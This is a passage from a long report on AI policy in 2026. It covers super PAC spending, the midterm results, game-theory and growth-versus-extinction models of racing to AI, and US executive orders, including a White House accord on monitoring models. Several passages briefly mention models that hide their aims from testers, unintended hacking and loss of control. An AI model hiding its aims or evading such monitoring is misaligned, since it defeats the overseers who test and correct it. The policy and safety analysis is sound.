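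In the CNBC figures, more people opposed a nearby data centre than supported a pause. This comparison doesn't test framing either, because the proposals are different and people can oppose a nearby data centre without having an opinion about AI.

### The money

A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums if it acts independently of candidates. Two networks of super PACs fought over AI policy in 2026. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national law that overrides state laws. Andreessen and his partner Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. Public First, which Anthropic backs, wants stronger safeguards. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that each network runs one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

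The best-known spending totals are $44.4 million for regulation and $27.9 million against it. The Israeli news site Ynet (2026) reports them in a summary of a Politico analysis. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, traces the same figures to a tracker that Transformer compiles from Federal Election Commission filings, and notes that the larger sum combines safety groups with populist ones, which have different aims. Other counts differ, but supporters of regulation spent more in all of them.

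| Count | For stricter rules | For lighter rules | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer's tracker, reported by Gage | $44.4 million | $27.9 million | Independent spending in federal filings, as of 6 November |
| CNBC, reported by UA.News | $39 million | About $34 million | Federal filings, as of 20 October |
| Bloomberg, reported by NDTV Profit | Over $63 million | At least $54 million | Public First's own figure, and spending by Leading the Future |

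Including donations to the parties' ordinary campaigns erases the lead. Musk alone put more than $445 million into the election. Andreessen and Horowitz contributed $116 million, mostly to Republicans (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026, *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*).

Many of the networks' advertisements did not mention AI. The Los Angeles Times' *'I got crushed'* (2026) describes one that praised an Oregon congresswoman for standing up to drug companies and another that quoted Trump's praise of a Utah congresswoman. The groups evidently thought that arguments about extinction or the race with China would not win those districts. Candidates raised the subject more readily. According to Ynet, Democrats ran no advertisements mentioning data centres between 2020 and 2024. In the 2026 campaign there were 659, and another 387 attacked the big technology companies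 directly.

### The defeat of Alex Bores

The most expensive fight was the June Democratic primary for a Manhattan seat. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Micah Lasher beat Bores 39 percent to 35 percent.

The result is weak evidence of what voters thought of regulation, because Lasher also campaigned on AI safety. The attacks may even have helped Bores by making him better known in a crowded field, as WUWM suggested before the vote. Leading the Future could still count the result as a success if it deterred other legislators from writing such laws. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) reported that the June primaries had hardly silenced candidates who favour safety rules. Fortune (2026) judged that AI companies had received very little for their money across 35 elections. By October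 Altman was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

### What did voters reject in November?

In November Democrats won control of Congress. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) attributes some of their victories to anger over data centres. Leading the Future's largest expenditure of the general election was in South Carolina, which Trump had won by 18 points in 2024. Two super PACs linked to the group spent $4.8 million on the Republican senator Darline Graham, but she lost to Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline". Scott Wiener of California and Manny Rutinel of Colorado, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws, won seats in the House.

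Both networks claimed success, but their win rates are weak evidence of it. Forty-one of the 48 candidates backed by Leading the Future won, but many were in safe seats. Public First won 10 of 17. Tomorrow Together, a smaller committee that supports regulating both AI and data centres, won all six races it spent money on. Ynet reports that Democrats won four Republican districts that the safety campaign focused on. Democrats were gaining across the country, so showing that the campaign caused these results would require a comparison with similar districts where it spent nothing.

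Supporting regulation did not protect Republicans, which is the strongest evidence that voters were rejecting Trump's party whatever they thought of AI. According to a Fortune tally that Stan cites, most Republicans backed by either network in the closest races lost. In Florida's 25th district, a group that favours stricter rules had spent nearly $857,000 on the Republican Scott Singer during the primaries, while Leading the Future's Democratic arm had spent $310,000 on Jared Moskowitz, who won. However, voters can't learn where a candidate stands on AI from advertisements that never mention it, so these results are better evidence of party loyalty than of indifference to AI.

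NBC's exit poll seems to support the other reading, since 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined the two subjects, so the result can't separate fear of AI from dislike of data centres. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #85* that larger shares named other concerns, including corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. They say it is unclear how much AI affected the congressional results, although their employer campaigns for AI safety and would have liked a clearer result.

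In local ballot measures, voters decided on data centres directly rather than choosing between parties. The industry lost 40 of 41 measures, across ten states, which is hard to explain as a vote against Trump. Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* objects that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some were bans while others only required approval or changed zoning rules. Such measures are also more likely to reach the ballot where opposition is already strong. Even so, the results are clear evidence of opposition to data centres. They don't show how voters view testing frontier models, and a data centre rejected by one town may be built in the next county.

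The claim that voters rejected unregulated AI therefore depends mostly on the polls, which show wide support for rules but don't show that many people chose a candidate over the issue. Politicians may act on the claim anyway. Representative Greg Casar, who chairs the progressive caucus in the House, called the election an "early tremor" of a much larger earthquake over AI. Senator Ed Markey said that technology executives would have to plant forests to supply the paper for all the subpoenas.

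## Whether racing is worth the risk

The Democrats who will control Congress from January can expect to hear that restraint at home lets China win. Even if Trump is right that whoever wins with AI wins, a country still has to weigh the benefits of winning against the danger of racing. Economists and game theorists have built small models of that choice. The models can't establish the most important probabilities, but they show which factual disagreements would change the decision. The simplest case is a country with no rival, which only has to decide whether faster growth is worth a chance of extinction.

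### Growth against extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones works through this case in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), which a journal published in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*. He supposes that advanced AI makes consumption grow at a yearly rate *g* and carries a yearly chance *d* of killing everyone. If consumption starts at 1, then after *T* years it is *c* = exp(*gT*), and the chance that humanity has survived is exp(−*dT*).

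Let *u*(*c*) be the well-being that a person gets from consuming *c*, with death counted as zero. A planner wants to make exp(−*dT*) × *u*(*c*) as large as possible. One more year of AI adds *g* × *c* × *u′*(*c*) to each survivor's well-being, where *u′*(*c*) is the value of one extra unit of consumption. The same year puts all of *u*(*c*) at risk with probability *d*. The planner should stop when the gain equals the expected loss, which gives the rule:

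*u*(*c*) / (*c* × *u′*(*c*)) = *g* / *d*

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones estimates it at about 6 for Americans today, because he values a 40-year-old's life at around $10 million, or $250,000 for each of 40 remaining years, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year. With *g* at 10 percent, five times the usual American rate, and *d* at 1 percent, the right side is 10. So the country should run the AI until people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption instead of six.

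How long that takes depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called gamma. At gamma = 1, well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling adds the same amount. The value of a year of life is then 6 + log *c*, which reaches 10 when consumption is 55 times today's. At 10 percent growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over that time is about one in three. At gamma = 2, well-being has a ceiling. The value of a year of life is 7*c* − 1, which reaches 10 once consumption has risen by 57 percent. The country then stops after about 4.5 years, with a 4 percent risk of extinction over that time.

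Jones says he made up the values of *d*, and the answer is very sensitive to them. If *d* is 2 percent, the right side is 5, already less than 6, so the country should never start at any of the values of gamma he tries. The dividing line is about 1.7 percent a year, and nobody can estimate the danger that precisely. The model does count against the idea that enough wealth would justify almost any gamble. In a second version, the only risk is taken at the outset and AI delivers infinite consumption immediately, but at gamma = 2 the planner should still refuse if the risk is above about 7 percent.

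### Longer lives

Andreessen objected to delay mainly because of the deaths AI could prevent, and Jones's results support him on this point. In the second version, at gamma = 2, growth of 10 percent justifies an extinction risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halves the yearly death rate, so that people live 200 years instead of 100, the limit rises to 29 percent. This is because extra consumption matters less and less to people who are already rich, while extra years of life are what extinction would take away.

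Concern for future generations brings the acceptable risk back down if AI brings only wealth. But if AI also lengthens lives, future people gain too, and the acceptable risk rises above 90 percent in one of Jones's examples. A simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year, gives 50 percent.

These high limits come from comparing AI now with no AI ever. If a country could build the same AI ten years later at lower risk, distant generations would get their longer lives either way, and only people who died during the delay would lose out. Jones acknowledges that waiting may be best while safety research is still lowering the risk. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs*, a post for the effective altruism movement, adds pauses to his model. An error in its code was corrected in August 2025, and in the corrected version, pausing is sometimes the best choice.

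The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* persuaded many readers to fear AI, considers whether to delay superintelligence in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. He counts only people alive now, who have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence reduced everyone's chance of dying to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. A 3 percent chance of 1,400 years is worth 42 expected years, so a person who cared only about expected years of life should accept a 97 percent chance of catastrophe.

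Hardly anyone would accept that, and Bostrom's fuller models allow for people who value distant years less than near ones. He still finds that high risks are often worth taking, but that doesn't mean they should be taken early. About 0.75 percent of the world's people die each year. On Bostrom's simple count, if the risk of catastrophe is 20 percent, a year's delay is worthwhile as long as it lowers that risk by a little over half a percentage point. Amodei, who thinks an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk, would expect a much larger reduction. Bostrom himself recommends what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means moving fast until developers have a very capable system and then pausing briefly before they deploy it fully.

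### A second country

A country with a rival can't choose the pace alone. The following game illustrates this with invented numbers. Two countries each decide whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets 6. If a race ends safely, the winner gets 10 and the loser 0. If there is a catastrophe, each loses 20. The chance of catastrophe is *q* if one country races and *p* if both do. If both race, each is equally likely to win.

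A country that races alone can expect 10(1 − *q*) − 20*q*, or 10 − 30*q*. If both race, each can expect 5(1 − *p*) − 20*p*, or 5 − 25*p*. A country that holds back while the other races can expect −20*q*. The table gives the results for a government that thinks the danger is low and for one that thinks it is high.

| What happens | Low danger (*q* = 2%, *p* = 5%) | High danger (*q* = 20%, *p* = 30%) |
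|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 6 | 6 |
| You race, the other holds back | 9.4 | 4 |
| Both race | 3.75 | −2.5 |
| You hold back, the other races | −0.4 | −4 |

If the danger is low, each country does better by racing whatever the other does. It gets 9.4 rather than 6 if the other holds back, and 3.75 rather than −0.4 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 3.75, although both would get 6 if they both held back. In this prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worth little without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it.

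If the danger is high, a country should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, because a payoff of 6 is better than 4, and race only if it expects its rival to race. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in which hunters can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a hare. The countries need assurance more than enforcement. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks the chance that the other will hold back is above about 43 percent.

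In general, racing alone stops being attractive once *q* passes about 13 percent. Whether to join a rival who is already racing depends on how much danger the second racer adds. If *q* is 20 percent, joining makes sense until *p* reaches 36 percent. Beyond that, a country does better by staying out, even if it is certain its rival will race. The model described earlier from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* excludes this case because it assumes that the risk is the same whether a state goes first or waits.

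Suppose one government believes the low figures and the other believes the high ones. The first will race whatever the second does. The second can see this, and because it prefers −2.5 to −4, it races too, although it expects the race to leave it with a net loss. More evidence of danger will help only if it convinces the first government, since the second is already worried.

### More competitors and better information

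Real competitors also choose how careful to be. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models that choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, since precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 minus that team's safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, which is how much they mind another team winning. At full enmity, they consider a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

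The table shows the chance of disaster when enmity is full and the maximum capability is 2, worked out from the model's rules.

| What each team knows | Two teams | Three teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 33% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 50% |
| Every team's capability | 42% | 53% |

A third team makes the race more dangerous. A team's precautions matter only if it wins, and with three teams each one wins less often. Cutting corners still improves a team's chances of winning by as much as before, so each team has less reason to be careful.

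More surprisingly, information can increase the risk. A team that knows nothing has to consider that it may be ahead and could win while being careful. Once a team learns that it is behind, it can win only by taking risks. The leader knows this too, so it can be only as careful as its lead allows, which in a close race is very little. Less enmity reduces the risk, because a team that can accept a rival's victory has less reason to gamble. Halving enmity cuts the risk for two fully informed teams from 42 percent to 23 percent.

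Governments may still have good reason to inspect each other's laboratories, because inspectors would check precautions, and the model covers only information about capability. The teams in the model can't observe each other's precautions or make an agreement about them. But the model does suggest that publishing a ranking of who is ahead, with no agreement on safety, could make a close race more dangerous.

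### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* argues that the game is, or can become, a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with a prisoner's dilemma in which racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3, a mutual race 2 and being left behind 0. They then lower the value of a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the value of racing alone to 3 because a winner might not be able to dominate the others. They also raise the value of mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation, which produces a stag hunt. They intend the numbers only to rank the outcomes.

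The last change matters most. In their tables, danger alone does not make holding back wise, because a payoff of 1 is still better than 0. After the second change, racing is no better than restraint against a country that holds back, but it is still better against one that races, so a cautious government would race. Their conclusion therefore depends on cooperation being available and valuable. They could have argued more strongly from danger by applying it to a country that races alone, as the illustration above does, because a misaligned AI could cause a disaster even if only one country races.

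Their account of how a race adds to the danger is more convincing. Much safety research consists of testing models for dangerous abilities or hidden aims. A bad result is useful only if the developer can then stop, and a race makes stopping difficult. OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra despite its testers' doubts fits this argument, although OpenAI's closest competitors were American. A race that doubles the pace of development would also halve the time researchers have to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it.

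Supporters of racing reply that alignment researchers need powerful models to study, and may soon use them as assistants, so slowing AI would also slow safety work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that this may be true of technical research but doubt that it is true of political work, because a better model does little to help a legislature pass a law or two governments reach a treaty. Even an AI that perfectly obeyed its owners could lead to war if a rival attacked to avoid being dominated by those owners.

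They also question whether winning the race would bring dominance. Proponents of racing seem to assume that at some level of capability, a state can dominate any rival whose AI is one level behind, but it may take a lead of fifteen levels. A lead that large would be hard to open because rivals can steal the model. By their account, AI companies' security reaches only the second or third of five security levels, and only the fifth would keep out a well-funded state. Rapid recursive self-improvement might open the gap anyway, but it would also make loss of control more likely, and a state that couldn't control its AI would gain nothing from its lead.

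Racing, like talk of a race, may push a rival to race too. Whether China is already racing is disputed, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum decline to say what a country should do if its rival is certain to race regardless. This is a considerable gap, because many hawks believe their country is in this position.

Aschenbrenner proposes that the United States build a lead and then use part of it to work on alignment. Rendall and colleagues argue that this would work only if China let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first, and then either accepted American terms or could be disarmed with tolerable losses. They add that an American monopoly could help a would-be dictator at home. The plan also requires whoever holds the lead to want to use it for safety, and Rendall and colleagues see little sign of that in the Trump administration.

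Even well-meaning competitors would face another problem. If many groups could build superintelligence and each judged for itself whether it would be safe, the least cautious group would decide for everyone. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 count of 72 projects in 37 countries working on AGI. If each had an independent 1 percent chance of wrongly deciding that its system was safe, there would be about an even chance that at least one would make that mistake. Few of those projects could build a frontier model today, so the risk is lower than this figure suggests, but it will grow if the cost of building one falls.

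Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, attacks the narrower policy of dropping safety rules to win the race. He points out that this policy makes sense only if the extra speed produces a lasting lead, the rules slow companies down enough to matter, and winning brings more security than careless deployment destroys.

Abiri argues that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, and he credits environmental standards with creating the electric-car makers Tesla and BYD. The comparison is loose, because car makers had years to adapt, while AI companies compete over months. His argument is more persuasive for disclosure rules than for rules that require long tests before release. It doesn't apply to a pause, which is meant to slow companies down. But someone who wants to race can accept his point about rules that burden companies little and keep those rules, which removes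 much of the supposed conflict between safety and winning.

### Could speed make war less likely?

Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell, argues the other side in "Racing Toward Clarity", her chapter of the RAND collection to which Fearon also contributed. She thinks faster development of AGI could make relations between states more stable. Governments may imagine the worst and act on it while nobody knows what AGI will be able to do or who will have it, and faster development would shorten that period. Rendall and colleagues cite the same chapter for a related hope, that AGI would be less prone than human leaders to the errors and emotions that cause wars.

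The argument is a useful challenge to the assumption that slower is always safer. A ten-year slowdown, with each side suspecting the other of cheating, might be more frightening than a quick race. But the argument holds only if AGI's arrival would end the uncertainty, and it might not. Rendall and colleagues note that AI is much harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of its abilities are often wrong. Two governments with AGI could still disagree about which was stronger, especially if both systems kept improving, and each might go to war expecting to win.

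Clarity could also give a country a reason to strike, if it showed that a rival was about to gain a permanent lead. If it showed that the two were nearly level, the model in *Racing to the Precipice* implies that both would cut corners on safety. Kreps is concerned with war and the model covers accidents, so both could be right, and a government would then have to decide which danger was greater.

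### How long a lead lasts

Several of these arguments depend on whether a leader stays ahead, and the figures so far suggest that leads don't last long. Stanford's 2025 AI Index, which Abiri cites, compared the best American and Chinese models on Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote for the better of two answers. The American lead fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, it shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in about a year, and on a set of mathematics problems from 24.3 points to 1.6. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times China's computing capacity for AI and received $109 billion in private AI investment in 2024, against China's $9.3 billion.

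Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, made a similar comparison for open-weight models. In October 2025 it estimated that they trailed the best models of any kind by about three months on average. A company could therefore expect to have an ability for roughly three months before anyone could download something comparable.

The real lead may well be longer. When two models both score near the top of a test, their scores are close even if one is much better at harder work. Arena votes measure which answer people like, and people may not notice a difference that matters to a weapons designer or an AI researcher. Both comparisons also cover only released models, and companies sometimes hold back their best ones, as Anthropic did when it delayed Mythos. The House committees found that much of China's progress came from capabilities extracted from American models. A follower that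 depends on copying can stay close behind, but it would have trouble taking the lead and would fall back if the leader stopped the copying.

Stanford and Epoch also took all these measurements before AI did much AI research. If a laboratory's own models now speed up its work, a three-month lead could grow, as it did in the earlier toy model of two laboratories, and past leads are poor evidence against that.

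If leads do stay short, a winner in the illustrative game might get only 6.5 and a loser 5, because rivals soon catch up. With the low estimates of danger, 2 percent and 5 percent, racing alone is then worth 5.97, slightly less than the 6 from mutual restraint. Holding back against a racer is worth 4.5, slightly more than the 4.46 from joining in. A government that thinks the danger is small should then hold back whatever its rival does, because winning would gain it so little.

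Short leads undermine the plan to win first and be careful afterwards, because they leave little time for caution. They also weaken the case for panic about China, since a country that finishes three months behind has not lost permanently. Hawks who say both that America is barely ahead and that any lead will be decisive need to explain why the next lead would be decisive when the last one wasn't.

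### What would change minds

Recursive self-improvement is the most likely answer, and it can be observed. If a company let AI run most of its research and its models then pulled steadily further ahead of its competitors' models, including on tests that no model had come close to mastering, Abiri's first objection would fail, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum would again have to assign a higher value to racing alone. If competitors still caught up within months even with AI running most of the leader's research, supporters of racing would lose their main reason for thinking that second place is fatal. A wide lead in software would still not prove that its owner could defeat a nuclear power, for the reasons Fearon gives.

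Opponents of racing should also change their view if alignment proved easier than they fear. The most persuasive evidence would be a training method that kept models honest as they became more capable, even when testers tried hard to break it and the models couldn't tell they were being tested. Such a method would lower both *p* and *q*, and if both were low enough, a race would be merely wasteful. Supporters of racing should change their view if the best available methods repeatedly produced models that hid their aims, and each new generation hid them better. Racing alone would then stop looking attractive even to a government that cared only about its own interests.

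The other important unknown is how a rival would respond to restraint. If the United States slowed a large training run in a way that China could verify, and China used the time to catch up, someone who sees the race as a stag hunt would have to lower their estimate of the odds of cooperation, perhaps below the point where holding back makes sense. If China slowed down too, a hawk could no longer say that a race was inevitable. Both sides are still guessing, because neither government has tried this.

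## How American policy moved between the camps

No American president has ordered an AI company to slow down. Joe Biden came closest to a binding federal safety rule with an executive order in October 2023, a few months after the heads of the leading laboratories had ranked the dangers of AI with those of pandemics and nuclear war. The order required developers of the most powerful models to give the government their safety test results, but Biden otherwise relied heavily on voluntary commitments, according to Geo News' *Trump signs AI order giving govt access to powerful models* (2026). The testing requirement reflected the safety camp's fears, and other parts of the order addressed the reformers' concerns about discrimination, privacy and workers.

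Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, and three days later called for a plan to secure American dominance in AI. In February Vance explained the change at a summit in Paris. He said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety, and that when a large company asks for safety rules, governments should ask whether the rules would help the public or the company. Andreessen, who had backed Vance's investment firm, had made the same argument about bootleggers.

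The AI Action Plan of July 2025, which Sacks helped to write, drew on three camps. Accelerationists got fewer rules, faster permits for data centres and support for open-weight models, and hawks got a promise to keep advanced chips from rivals. The plan also called for agencies to fund research on how models work and how to control them, and to test frontier models for national security risks. Safety advocates had long wanted both, but the administration justified the testing by citing the threat of cyberattacks and weapons, not the chance that people might lose control of AI.

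### The states write the binding rules

The safety camp did better in the states. Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB-1047 in 2024 but signed a milder law, SB 53, a year later. SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise the alarm. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, gives developers only 72 hours to report. Neither law requires a company to pass a test before releasing a model. Illinois acted on the reformers' argument. Since January 2026, its civil-rights law has forbidden employers to use AI in ways that discriminate against workers or applicants.

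Technology companies want one national rule instead of separate state laws. Their trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that overriding state laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so the estimate depends on the assumption that state laws slow adoption a great deal, which the group needs to prove.

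The industry's allies in Washington have tried to override the state laws, or to stop new ones, at least eight times.

| Date | Attempt | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | The Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| November 2025 | Similar language for the annual defence bill | Congress left it out |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365, against state AI laws | A federal task force now exists to sue states |
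| February 2026 | A White House letter against a Utah bill | The bill died in the state senate |
| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | Congress has not passed one |
| June 2026 | A House draft that would override state laws for three years | 203 state legislators signed a letter against it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that federal rules displace conflicting state AI laws | Privacy advocates deny that the agency has this power |
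| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar some state duties on developers | Its Democratic author is rewriting it to spare stricter state laws |

Republicans controlled both houses of Congress when the moratorium failed. The law firm Jones Walker points out in *AI After The Midterms* (2026) that 99 senators agreed that suppressing state law was not the answer, but did not agree on AI policy more broadly. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* that Republicans tried again that autumn. Members of both parties resisted.

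Trump then acted alone with a December order that set up a Justice Department task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws, and cut off states with "onerous" ones from part of a federal broadband fund. A president can't repeal a state law by order, as Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center has argued at each step, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). But he can make one more expensive to keep. Colorado is the best evidence that this pressure works. xAI and the Justice Department sued over its 2024 AI Act, and the state replaced it with a weaker law based on consumer notices before any court had ruled. But Governor Jared Polis had doubted the act from the day he signed it, so the lawsuits may only have hastened its replacement.

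In Utah the White House opposed an AI bill proposed by a member of its own party, Doug Fiefia. The bill would require large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days, and it would let whistleblowers sue. A House committee approved it without dissent. The White House then told the state senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In June Fiefia beat a sitting state senator in a Republican primary by 69.5 percent to 30.5, and he plans to bring the bill back. One primary doesn't show that voters cared about the bill, but opposing the White House on AI evidently didn't prevent him from winning.

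### The order that Trump pulled and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Mythos model to only about 50 organisations, because Mythos was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026) says this release and OpenAI's announcement of a similar system reshaped the administration's approach. Officials drafted an order inviting companies to let the government examine their strongest models up to 90 days before release. Some officials had publicly compared the idea to a Food and Drug Administration for AI.

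Trump planned to sign the order on 21 May and had invited technology executives to the ceremony. Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks each spoke to him between the evening before and that morning, and he called off the signing. One source told Axios that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted" (*Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*, 2026). According to Semafor's *Elon Musk Mark Zuckerberg derail Trump AI order*, the callers succeeded because they could appeal to accelerationists at the National Economic Council and in Vance's office. Trump said he called it off because the United States was leading China and he didn't want to get in the way of that. In *AI Governance by Phone Call* (2026), the legal scholars Frazier and Rozenshtein noted that a few calls had stopped the order even though it disclaimed any mandatory authority.

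Twelve days later Trump signed a nearly identical order. It cut the period from 90 days to 30, though the industry had wanted about 14. Tech Times' *Trump AI Executive Order Signed* (2026) relays a report that Sacks, who had left his White House post in March, also secured the clause ruling out mandatory licences. But Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026) found that the May draft had already ruled them out. The calls therefore seem to have gained the industry little beyond the shorter period.

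The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) has the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as "covered", using classified tests of hacking ability. Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days, or as little as one, before they release it to other trusted partners, which usually happens before public release. The tests cover only what a model could do to computer systems, so a model that hid its aims but was poor at hacking would not be covered. That focus reflects the hawks' concern with enemies and criminals, but the order opens with the accelerationist claim that America leads because it refuses to regulate too much.

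Altman said the order "gets the balance right". Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute welcomed it but wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous releases. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, had the opposite concern. He told Lennett's publication that officials could use a supposedly voluntary arrangement to gain control over AI, including over what models may output. A company that sells to the government may indeed find it hard to decline. The administration has since settled the details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*.

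### From refusal to self-policing

When Amodei called for a slowdown in September, Trump blamed "negative forces" for "bringing up things that won't happen". Sacks argued that if OpenAI and Anthropic think the frontier is moving too fast, they can slow down without using Washington to restrain their competitors. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, agreed. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) summarises Sacks's answer as "Slow *yourselves* down." The summer's pauses showed that companies can slow down on their own for a few weeks, but Sacks's answer does not deal with the competitive pressure that made them want a common rule.

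Johnson also wanted Trump, congressional leaders and the laboratories' heads to meet, and on 29 September Trump hosted the executives at the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Musk's SpaceXAI signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models during training and use, to check that they stay aligned in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats and do not hack or enter systems in unintended ways.
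- An internal team verifies that this monitoring works and fixes what doesn't.
- Outside auditors independently assess the controls.
- An independent committee of the board reads both sets of audit reports and makes the company act on them.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". It has no formal means of enforcement.

The design resembles the way public companies check their accounts, with internal controls, internal auditors, an outside firm and a board committee. But financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules written by others. No such rules exist for alignment, and the Accord leaves the companies to write them together. The Accord is also narrower than Amodei's plan, since its auditors may not get the same access to the laboratories as employees and it sets no limits on the pace of progress. It takes much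 of its vocabulary, including alignment and unintended hacking, from the safety camp but adopts the accelerationists' remedy, which leaves every decision with the company.

### The Super Intelligence Force and the FTC

On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force", led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to coordinate federal policy. The force reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton's three vice chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office and was previously a managing partner at Andreessen's firm.

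The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which gave it 120 days, until 12 February 2027, to work out what the government should do. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the members discussed no new laws or rules but warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification of incidents. They also commissioned a study of AI's risks in three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The last of these is the safety camp's main subject. But according to RedState's *Trump’s 'Super Intelligence Force' Has a Huge Challenge* (2026), the study will come from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, which Sacks co-chairs.

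At its meeting on 12 November, the task force looked for ways to get banks, power companies and other critical businesses to report AI-powered attacks without fear of legal trouble. Michael described progress on national standards for AI developers to report their own incidents. According to the broadcaster CNA, developers have often disclosed such incidents weeks or months late, and sometimes only after independent researchers found them. The administration also needs help from Congress, because a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about digital threats expires in December.

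On 3 December officials met the Accord's signatories and announced deadlines. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce how it will implement its controls. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum standards for those controls, and they "will aim to" have their board committees meet, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The deadline for hiring auditors therefore falls a month before the deadline for the standards. Even so, anyone can now check whether a company has hired an auditor on time, which was not possible under the September text.

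Andrew Ferguson of the FTC has opened an inquiry into several leading AI companies over possible unfair or deceptive practices, and Baker Botts expects the agency to use its power to compel executives to testify and hand over documents. Ferguson also warns against companies that use safety fears to lobby for rules that would give them a "moat". He therefore shares the accelerationists' suspicion of safety rules while controlling the administration's strongest tool for enforcing safety promises. If a company tells customers that it tests its models carefully and does not, the FTC can treat this as deception even though no law required the tests. That could give the Accord legal as well as moral force, but it could also lead companies to promise less. Reformers can expect less from the agency, which in August stopped pursuing companies whose systems disadvantage a group without any intention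 to discriminate.

### What moves the president

Ideas about AI have reached Trump through appointments, campaign money, lobbying, shocks and his own preferences. These channels had different effects in 2026.

Shocks did the most to change the agenda. The June order followed Mythos, and the Accord and the task force followed the attack on Hugging Face. Three weeks before Trump signed the Accord's text, he had shown no sign of wanting such an agreement. But he responded to both shocks with voluntary schemes rather than compulsion.

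Appointments gave accelerationists contacts inside the White House, but they could influence policy without holding office. Sacks had left his post two months before he helped to stop the May order, which White House staff had believed he supported. The president trusted him and he could call the president directly, which gave him more influence than the national security officials who wanted 90 days.

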